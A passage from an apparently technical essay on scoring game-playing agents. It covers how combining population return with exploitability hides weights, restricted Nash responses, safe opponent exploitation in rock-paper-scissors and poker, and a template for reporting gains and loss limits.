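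Adding harmless opponents changes how much each result contributes to the aggregate score. Suppose a tester adds 43 copies of RandBot to the population. Every agent breaks even against them on average, so its return halves while its worst result stays the same. Phasenbott's aggregate score would fall to 4.4 and the learner's to 35.6, turning a near-tie into a gap of 31 points even though both agents play as before. Near-duplicate opponents have a milder version of this effect. Marble and Granite, two bots with almost identical results, count twice in the average, but they affect the maximum no more than one of them would alone.

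Easy opponents can also account for most of an agent's average return. Lanctot and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters that predicts the opponent's next move and plays the move that beats it. The model had a return of 201.0 and an aggregate score of 155.2. Two thirds of its total winnings came from six of the 43 bots, including one that always plays Rock and one that cycles through the moves in order. Without those six, its return would be 78.7 and its aggregate score 32.9, but its worst loss would be the same.

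### Weights hidden in the scale

Shen and How's scores both run from 0 to 1 between the same two reference agents, but combining them still weights the results, because the gap between the reference agents determines how much each unit of reward counts. If the gap is wider for one exploiter than for the other, a unit of reward counts for less against that exploiter.

Suppose, as before, that the first exploiter earns 100 from the ensemble-trained agent and 40 from the oracle agent, and that the second earns 100 from the ensemble-trained agent and 160 from the oracle agent. The table compares two other agents, P and Q. Its last column shows the results if a different training run produces a more exploitable oracle agent, from which the second exploiter earns 220.

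| Agent | First exploiter earns | Second exploiter earns | Total with the original oracle agent | Total with the more exploitable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55 | 130 | 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| Q | 76 | 106 | 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30 | 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 |

The order of P and Q reverses because a third agent got worse, although P, Q and both exploiters earn exactly what they did before.

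The hidden weights in the real experiment can be calculated from the area between the curves. On the swimmer, w = 0.55 reproduces the published areas, so the two reference gaps are in the ratio 0.55 to 0.45. A unit of reward lost to the second exploiter therefore lowers the total about 1.2 times as much as a unit won from the first exploiter raises it. On the ant, the same calculation gives about 1.7, though the ant's published scores are not fully consistent. Shen and How did not choose either number, and the two totals weight gains and losses differently under the same heading.

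### How a weak exploiter raises the score

When a score subtracts exploitability, a less thorough search for weaknesses makes the agent look better. For example, when the 43 bots played each other, the strongest opponents won only about 75% as much overall as trained exploiters did. For most individual bots, the share was between 50% and 100%.

If that range applied to Phasenbott, a trained exploiter would win between 112 and 223 points from it, and its aggregate score would be between 9 and 121. The learner's would be between 71 and 120. Their near-tie could therefore hide a lead of about 110 points for the learner or about 49 points for Phasenbott.

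Hennes and colleagues used the same three measures in Leduc poker with only three opponents: an approximate equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and a player that folds whenever it can. Over matches of 100 hands, their strongest method had an average return of 49.3, a worst loss of 4.4 and an aggregate score of 44.9. The equilibrium strategy had a worst loss of zero and an aggregate score of 39.8. The researchers took their method's worst loss of 4.4 as evidence that it is robust.

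That conclusion is too strong, because the worst loss always came against the equilibrium strategy, which does not look for weaknesses. It seems quite possible that an exploiter could win more than 9.5 over 100 hands, or about 0.1 a hand, which would put the method behind the equilibrium strategy. The program with the highest score in this experiment estimates how often its opponent folds, and bluffs relentlessly against one that always folds. None of the three opponents folds for a while to encourage the bluffing and then starts to call.

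### Which part changed

A developer who sees the combined score change also needs to know why. Lanctot and colleagues tested their move-predicting agent with language models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| 1 billion | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
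| 70 billion | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

When the model grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the aggregate score rose by 122 points, but only 2.4 of those came from a higher return. The largest model lost much less to the strongest bots and won less from some weaker ones. For example, winnings from a bot called Inocencio fell from 793 points a match to 382. Someone who saw only the aggregate score might conclude that the larger model had become much better at taking advantage of opponents.

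The aggregate score can also fall while an agent gets better at winning. When the regret-minimising learner kept a record for each possible result of the last two rounds instead of a single record, its aggregate score dropped from 119.58 to 73.59. Its return rose from 167.99 to 173.52, but its exploitability more than doubled, from 48.41 to 99.93. A developer who took the lower score to mean that the learner had become worse at predicting opponents would have tried to improve its predictions instead of reducing its exploitability.

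### A mistake that the separate results reveal

The benchmark's published results contain an arithmetic error in one agent's score. The agent remembers the last ten rounds and uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value for each move in each situation. Its population return is −0.52 and its exploitability is 8.62, so its aggregate score, which is return minus exploitability, should be −9.14. The published paper gives 8.10. A two-page workshop summary by Lanctot and colleagues repeats the 8.10 in its table, gives 8.2 in its text, and names this agent as the best baseline. Hennes and colleagues later printed the correct value, −9.1, without mentioning the change.

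With the correct value, the best agent in the original table of baselines is a Boltzmann DQN, which scored 1.55. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move, then picks at random, favouring moves with higher estimates. A version that remembers the whole match scored 7.60 in a separate table, just ahead of the 7.13 scored by the IMPALA algorithm playing against another copy of itself. These margins are too small to show which baseline is best. Uniform play scored −9.31 in the same table, although its true score is zero, because its exploitability of 9.31 is the highest of 43 noisy averages. RandBot, which also plays uniformly, scored −0.96 over 1,000 matches per opponent.

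Hennes and colleagues remark that the Q-learning agent scored lower than RandBot. It scored slightly higher than uniform play measured the same way, but the two are practically indistinguishable. The agent had probably learned almost nothing. Training lasted at most a million matches, or a billion rounds, so it can't have seen most of the 3.5 billion possible ten-round histories.

The slip therefore made an agent that plays much like a random player look like the best baseline. The two separate results make this easy to spot, since −0.52 and 8.62 are almost the same as the 0 and 9.31 for uniform play, whereas the aggregate score of 8.10 looks like a modest success.

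### The case for a single number

A single score is still useful because developers who train hundreds of versions of an agent need a rule for choosing one, as does an automated search. Lanctot and colleagues compared training settings by aggregate score when they developed PopRL, an agent that practises against the 43 bots and a copy of itself. The best settings gave a return of 258.00 and an exploitability of 10.98. Any consistent comparison of all the settings would have needed some rule for weighing return against exploitability, even an unwritten one.

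A combined score is also much better than return alone. In one of Hennes and colleagues' variants, the language model wrote programs without any information about the opponents. These programs had a return of 135.3, slightly higher than the 130.2 of a variant that received descriptions of the opponents. But they lost 614.2 points a match to their toughest opponent, while the other variant lost 66.7. The aggregate scores were −478.9 and 63.5, so the variant with descriptions ranks higher, as almost anyone would want.

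Subtraction makes some sense in this benchmark because both numbers are in points per match. Lanctot and colleagues describe equal weights as one simple choice and allow others, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. They also say that other games may need other measures, and that the scores are meant for this challenge rather than for comparing learning algorithms in general.

The return and the worst loss can be combined because they share a unit, but they are not necessarily equally important. The agent earns its return against typical opponents and suffers its worst loss against one particular opponent, so how much each contributes to its actual results depends on how often it plays each kind of match.

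### Weights based on how often each opponent appears

A weighted sum is justified when the weights are the expected frequencies of each kind of opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, use this reasoning to explain restricted responses. Suppose a poker programmer has a model of a rival program, but the rival's designer has since released a new version. The programmer might expect the new version to play 75% of hands exactly like the old one. It could play the other 25% in any way, so the programmer prepares for the worst. The restricted response is the strategy with the best average result under those assumptions.

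A tester can score finished agents in the same way. If a fraction x of the agent's matches will be against its worst opponent, and the rest against opponents like those in the test population, then in rock-paper-scissors

expected score = (1 − x) × population return − x × exploitability

This ranks agents in the same order as the earlier formula with w = x/(1 − x), where x is the share of matches played against the worst opponent. The benchmark's aggregate score uses a weight of 1, which corresponds to x = 0.5, so it suits an agent that will probably meet its worst opponent in half of its matches. Phasenbott is a better choice than Shofar when x is below about 46%. If the worst opponent appears in one match in ten, Phasenbott would average about 198 points and Shofar about 135.

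These calculations still depend on a good estimate of exploitability. They also treat x as fixed by the setting, but it may depend on the agent. An opponent that discovers how to win 112 points a match has a good reason to come back and tell others, so a more exploitable agent may meet its worst opponent more often.

Small errors in x can also have large effects. Take the Rock-leaning opponent from the first section. The policy with the highest expected score changes abruptly at two values of x:

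| Share of rounds against the worst-case opponent | Best policy | Gain against the Rock-leaning opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/9 and 1/3 | Rock one third, Paper two thirds | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Below 1/9 | Always Paper | 0.25 | 1 |

If the tester's estimate of x drops from 12% to 10%, the exploitability of the recommended policy triples. Another policy has an exploitability of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1, but its weighted sum at best ties with the others, at x = 1/3. At any other x, some other policy scores higher.

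Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted response is also the best response to the model among all strategies within some limit on exploitability. Choosing a weight therefore also sets a limit, but one that isn't known in advance. If x is a rough guess, it may be easier to choose the limit directly. Hodges and Lehmann proposed this for statistical decisions in general in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952). They would first rule out any procedure whose worst case is more than a set amount worse than the best achievable worst case. From the rest, they would pick the one with the best average result according to a guess based on experience.

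## Setting a limit on losses and comparing agents within it

A tester who sets a loss limit can compare agents without adding the two results together. The tester plots each agent on a graph, with its gain on one axis and the worst loss anyone found on the other. One agent beats another outright if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent beats outright form the frontier. Whoever will use the agent can then follow Hodges and Lehmann's approach and pick the agent with the highest gain among those whose loss is within the limit.

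The numbers for a small example come from Li and Huang's tests of agents against six opponents in Leduc poker. Some agents played restricted responses with a fixed model probability p, and others adjusted p to stay within a budget.

| Agent | Gain (chips a hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed p = 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Fixed p = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
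| Budget of 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Fixed p = 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |
| Budget of 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.254 |

Only the last agent is off the frontier, and by margins too small to matter. The best choice is the agent with p = 0.3 when the loss limit is 0.10, and the agent with a budget of 0.15 when the limit is 0.20.

The graph does not show whether an agent enforces its limit or, like the agents with a fixed p, only happened to stay under it. In Liar's Dice, responses with a high p to an inaccurate model reached 0.44, exceeding the budget of 0.05. The tester should therefore mark each limit as enforced or only observed.

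A point also depends on which opponents the agent plays. With p fixed at 0.5, Li and Huang's agent gained 0.370 a hand from opponents with isolated blunders and 0.017 from opponents with many small mistakes.

In a large game, the worst loss a tester finds is only a lower bound on the agent's true worst loss. An agent that stays below the limit in testing could still exceed it against an exploiter the tester did not try.

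### Strategies that are safe to within a limit

McCracken and Bowling formalized the loss limit in 2004. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines a strategy as ε-safe if its worst-case average payoff is no more than ε below the game value, which means its exploitability is at most ε. An agent with a model of its opponent can then play the ε-safe best response, the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against that model.

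In rock-paper-scissors, the ε-safe best response to the Rock-leaning opponent for ε up to 1/3 is to play Rock with probability 1/3, Paper with probability 1/3 + ε and Scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. The agent then gains ε/2 a round on average. When ε is above 1/3, the agent never plays Scissors and gains (1 + ε)/8 a round on average.

McCracken and Bowling's algorithm changes ε as the match goes on. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, give the rule as

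new ε = old ε + f(t + 1) + (agent's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move − game value)

Here f(t) is a small extra allowance for round t, such as β/t with β constant. The agent's allowance grows when the opponent's move helps the agent and shrinks when the move hurts it. Since the agent never risks more than its current allowance, its total expected loss below the game value cannot exceed the sum of the extra allowances. With f(t) = 1/t, this limit is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

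The average loss per round therefore approaches zero, but only as the match becomes very long. Jeary and Turrini consider this the method's main theoretical drawback. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues called the method computationally infeasible even for moderately sized games and noted that researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues' restricted responses, described earlier, are a practical way to compute such strategies. They use a modified game in which, before each hand, a random event hidden from the agent determines how the opponent may play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the agent's model of it; otherwise, it may play freely. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a restricted Nash response. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response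 to the model. Existing equilibrium solvers can handle the modified game, and each response took less than a day to compute on one processor.

The proof that every restricted response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε has three steps:

1. Let ε be the response's exploitability. The opponent can only choose its play in the free hands, so it does as much damage there as possible. The agent averages the game value minus ε in those hands.
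2. Any other ε-safe strategy would average at least as much in the free hands, because no opponent can push it lower.
3. If that other strategy also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game overall. This is impossible, because the agent's strategy is already a best response in that game.

The value of p also limits exploitability directly. An ordinary equilibrium strategy would earn at least the game value in the modified game, so the restricted response must do so too. Its gain against the model, weighted by p, therefore has to cover its exploitability, weighted by 1 − p:

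exploitability ≤ gain against the model × p / (1 − p)

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out this bound in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. At p = 0.5 exploitability cannot exceed the gain, while at p = 0.9 it can be nine times as large. Exploitability is often much lower than the bound allows. They tested a version for large games that searches only part of the way ahead, and in Leduc poker with p = 0.5 its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain. They also found that the agent could gain more than twice as much as the most profitable equilibrium strategy while its exploitability stayed close to zero.

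Johanson and colleagues plotted gain against exploitability for two poker programs. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, so giving up a little of the gain from a full best response removes most of its exploitability.

They also played the strategies in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built a model of each of seven programs, typically from five million hands, and computed an approximate best response and a restricted response. They chose p so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand. The table shows four of the seven programs. "Others" is the average against the six remaining programs and a near-equilibrium program.

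| Program modelled | Best response: that program | Best response: others | Restricted response: that program | Restricted response: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |

The best response to A80 lost to all seven other opponents, including A60, a very weak program. Every restricted response averaged a profit against the other opponents, but a smaller one than the near-equilibrium program, which earned between 51 and 59 against the same groups. However, the near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60, compared with 582 for the restricted response.

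The researchers computed the strategies in a simplified version of poker with about 6.5 billion game states, and the figure of 100 millibets comes from that version. Exploitability may be higher in full limit hold'em, which is far larger. The result is good evidence that restricted responses do well against varied opponents, but it does not establish a limit on losses in the full game.

The researchers also tested two adaptive players against two held-out programs from other developers. Each player had four counter-strategies and a learning rule for choosing among them. In 1,000-hand matches, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, but the player with best responses did poorly.

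Five million hands is far more data than most agents will have. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) introduced a related method that also works with very limited data. It applies the restriction at each decision instead of once per hand, so the agent can rely on the model more in some situations than in others. Li and Huang's agents use this form.

### Risking what the opponent has given away

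An agent can sometimes exploit its opponent without risking a result below the game value over the whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured in earlier work that this was impossible, but they showed how to do it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that leave the opponent worse off even against an equilibrium strategy, such as folding the best possible hand in poker.

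Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy breaks even against uniform play. An agent that must never risk falling below the game value therefore has to play uniformly forever, even against an opponent that always plays Rock.

Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move, Forfeit, which loses the opponent a point whatever the agent plays. If the opponent forfeits once, the agent has a point it can risk. It can then play Paper for one round, and if the opponent plays Scissors, the agent is back at zero. If the opponent plays Rock, the agent has two points to risk.

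The agent can risk only what it has won in expectation. If it plays uniformly and wins ten rounds in a row against Rock, its allowance stays at zero, because those wins were luck. In poker, the agent must also estimate what the opponent would have done with other cards. In Jeary and Turrini's account, it assumes the worst case consistent with the cards and actions it saw, so it never overestimates a gift.

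Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed several ways to use the allowance. One agent risks up to its full allowance in every round. Another plays an equilibrium strategy until the allowance covers the exploitability of a full best response. A third saves its allowance for the end of the match.

These agents can be very exploitable in a single round. An agent with three chips to spare may play a strategy with an exploitability of 3, which would exceed a limit of 0.15 a hand. Li and Huang's budgeted agent stays within that limit, but it can fall below the game value over the whole match. A tester therefore has to say whether the limit applies to each hand or to the match total.

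### What to measure the loss from

Researchers also disagree about what to measure losses against. McCracken and Bowling, and Ganzfried and Sandholm, use the game value. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too strict for large games, where nobody can compute an exact equilibrium and every available strategy is exploitable to some extent. It proposes adaptation safety, which requires only that the agent never becomes more exploitable than its starting strategy.

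In one example, an agent starts by playing Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter of the time each. It loses 0.25 a round to an opponent that always plays Scissors. If it swaps the probabilities of Rock and Paper, it wins 0.25 a round instead, and its exploitability stays at 0.25.

Jeary and Turrini define prime-safety relative to the starting strategy's worst-case payoff. Their definition requires the agent to meet this floor in every round, but their algorithms accumulate gifts as Ganzfried and Sandholm's do, and their proof covers only the total payoff over the match. An agent can therefore become more exploitable than its starting strategy after the opponent has passed up chances to exploit it.

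The next table applies four standards to agents playing rock-paper-scissors with Forfeit. Agents A and B start with Ge and colleagues' Paper-heavy strategy, and C and D start with uniform play.

| Agent | Exploitability at most 0.15 in every round | Match total never below the game value | Match total never below the starting strategy's worst case | Never more exploitable than the starting strategy |
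|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never changes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B: plays Paper for one round after the opponent plays Rock twice | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C: plays Paper for one round after the opponent forfeits | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D: moves to a strategy with exploitability 0.1 without waiting for a gift | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All totals are expected values against the worst opponent. Each Rock earns agent B 0.25, which is 0.5 above the floor of −0.25, so two Rocks put it 1 point above the floor. Always playing Paper could reduce that margin by at most 0.75 points.

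Standards based on the starting strategy can favor an agent that starts with a bad one. Agent A is more exploitable than agent D, but it passes both of those standards because it was already that exploitable at the start.

Jeary and Turrini tested an agent on a six-card version of Kuhn poker and gave it four starting strategies, three of which came from simpler versions of the game. Against a random opponent, the agent earned 0.270 a hand with the best starting strategy and 0.481 with the most exploitable one, probably because the lower floor on its results let it take larger risks.

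In a second version with four bet sizes, the opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for 900. The agent with the weakest start averaged −0.155 a hand, which was better than the −0.223 it would have earned without adapting. It passed prime-safety because its result was well above its floor of −0.297, but it failed the older standard because the result was about 0.10 below the game value.

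Ge and colleagues are right that an agent in a large game cannot be expected to have zero exploitability, but a tester can allow some loss and still measure it relative to the game value. If the players alternate seats, the two seats' values cancel, so the game value is not an obstacle.

Adaptation safety instead concerns whether adapting made the agent less safe. A developer can sometimes guarantee it without calculating exploitability. Ge and colleagues' method recomputes the agent's strategy for the rest of a hand, requiring that a best-responding opponent do no better from any situation it could be in. In tests on Leduc and a larger poker game, the resulting strategies were less exploitable than the starting ones, even when the opponent model was inaccurate.

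The best solution is to report the loss relative to the game value for both the starting strategy and the adapted ones, so that readers can apply whichever standard they prefer.

### Choosing between two agents

In Li and Huang's main comparison, which agent is better depends on the limit on losses. The mixture, an agent that played a best response in half of hands, gained 0.227 chips a hand, and its highest exploitability was 2.04. The budgeted agent gained 0.209, and its highest exploitability was 0.150. The budgeted agent is better under any limit from 0.150 up to 2.04, and the mixture is better only if the user can accept a loss of 2.04 chips a hand.

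Someone without a limit in mind can calculate how common a worst-case opponent would have to be for the budgeted agent to come out ahead. If a fraction x of hands are against such an opponent, the agents' average results are

mixture: 0.227(1 − x) − 2.04x

budgeted agent: 0.209(1 − x) − 0.150x

These are equal when x = 0.018/1.908, or about 0.94%, so the budgeted agent is better once more than about one hand in 106 is against a worst-case opponent. If 5% of hands were against such an opponent, the budgeted agent would average 0.191 a hand and the mixture 0.114. At 10%, the mixture would barely break even.

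The 1% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The remaining hands are against opponents like the 24 scripted ones in the test, in the same proportions.
- The agents have already had time to adapt. The gains come from the last fifth of 800-hand matches, and both agents start close to equilibrium.
- The worst-case opponent knows the agent's current strategy and always meets it at its most exploitable. The figure of 2.04 is the highest that any of the mixture's strategies reached in 240 matches. If both agents' exploitability averaged a quarter of its maximum in those hands, the threshold would rise to 3.7%.
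- The worst-case hands do not change what the agent learns. In a real match, the opponent might first have to lose chips to lead the agent into an exploitable strategy.
- The difference in gain is really 0.018. Li and Huang's comparison gives no confidence interval for it. If the true difference were twice as large, the threshold would be 1.9%. If it were zero, the budgeted agent would be better for any x above zero.
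- The user cares only about average winnings. Someone who could not afford a long losing run would have a stronger reason to choose the budgeted agent.

Estimating x is the hardest part of the calculation, which also leaves out opponents that exploit the agent only partially. Still, the threshold stays below 4% under each of these changes. The mixture makes sense only for someone confident that skilled adversaries will be rare.

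### What to report

The following template covers both measurements. The last column fills it in for Li and Huang's budgeted agent in Leduc poker.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Origin, degree of novelty and strength of each, and whether it adapts | 24 scripted fixed opponents and 3 adaptive ones |
| Interaction budget | Match length, number of matches, and when the agent may update | 800 hands; 10 matches per fixed opponent and 5 per adaptive one; updates after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 |
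| Loss limit | Size, reference point, whether it covers a hand or a match, and whether the agent enforces it | 0.15 chips a hand from the game value, enforced |
| Exploiter methods and compute | Every method tried, the number of attackers, and the computing each used | Exact best response, 3 milliseconds per strategy |
| Gain | Result against each opponent, the baseline, and the part of the match it covers | Average of 0.209 over the last fifth of the match; clear gains against 13 of 24 opponents |
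| Worst loss before adaptation | Exploitability of the starting strategy | Close to 0 |
| Worst loss during adaptation | Largest loss in a hand and over a match, including against decoys | Largest expected loss in a hand 0.063, against an opponent that recalculated its best response |
| Worst loss after adaptation | Exploitability of the final strategies from different matches | No separate figure, but at most 0.150 |
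| Uncertainty in gain | Confidence interval, and what counts as one observation | No interval for the difference from the mixture |
| Uncertainty in loss | Sampling error in fresh games, and whether the figure is exact or a lower bound | Exact best response, with a tolerance of 0.005 for solver error |

Each gain on the graph should have an error bar. If a loss is only a lower bound, the tester can add an arrow towards larger losses to show that a better exploiter might move the point that way. When the uncertainty is too large to tell which of two agents gains more, reporting a tie is better than ranking them.

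An unmeasured loss should be left blank, not entered as zero. For example, Li and Huang's method that waits for proof of profit has a known gain, but it can't be plotted on the graph until someone measures how much it can lose.
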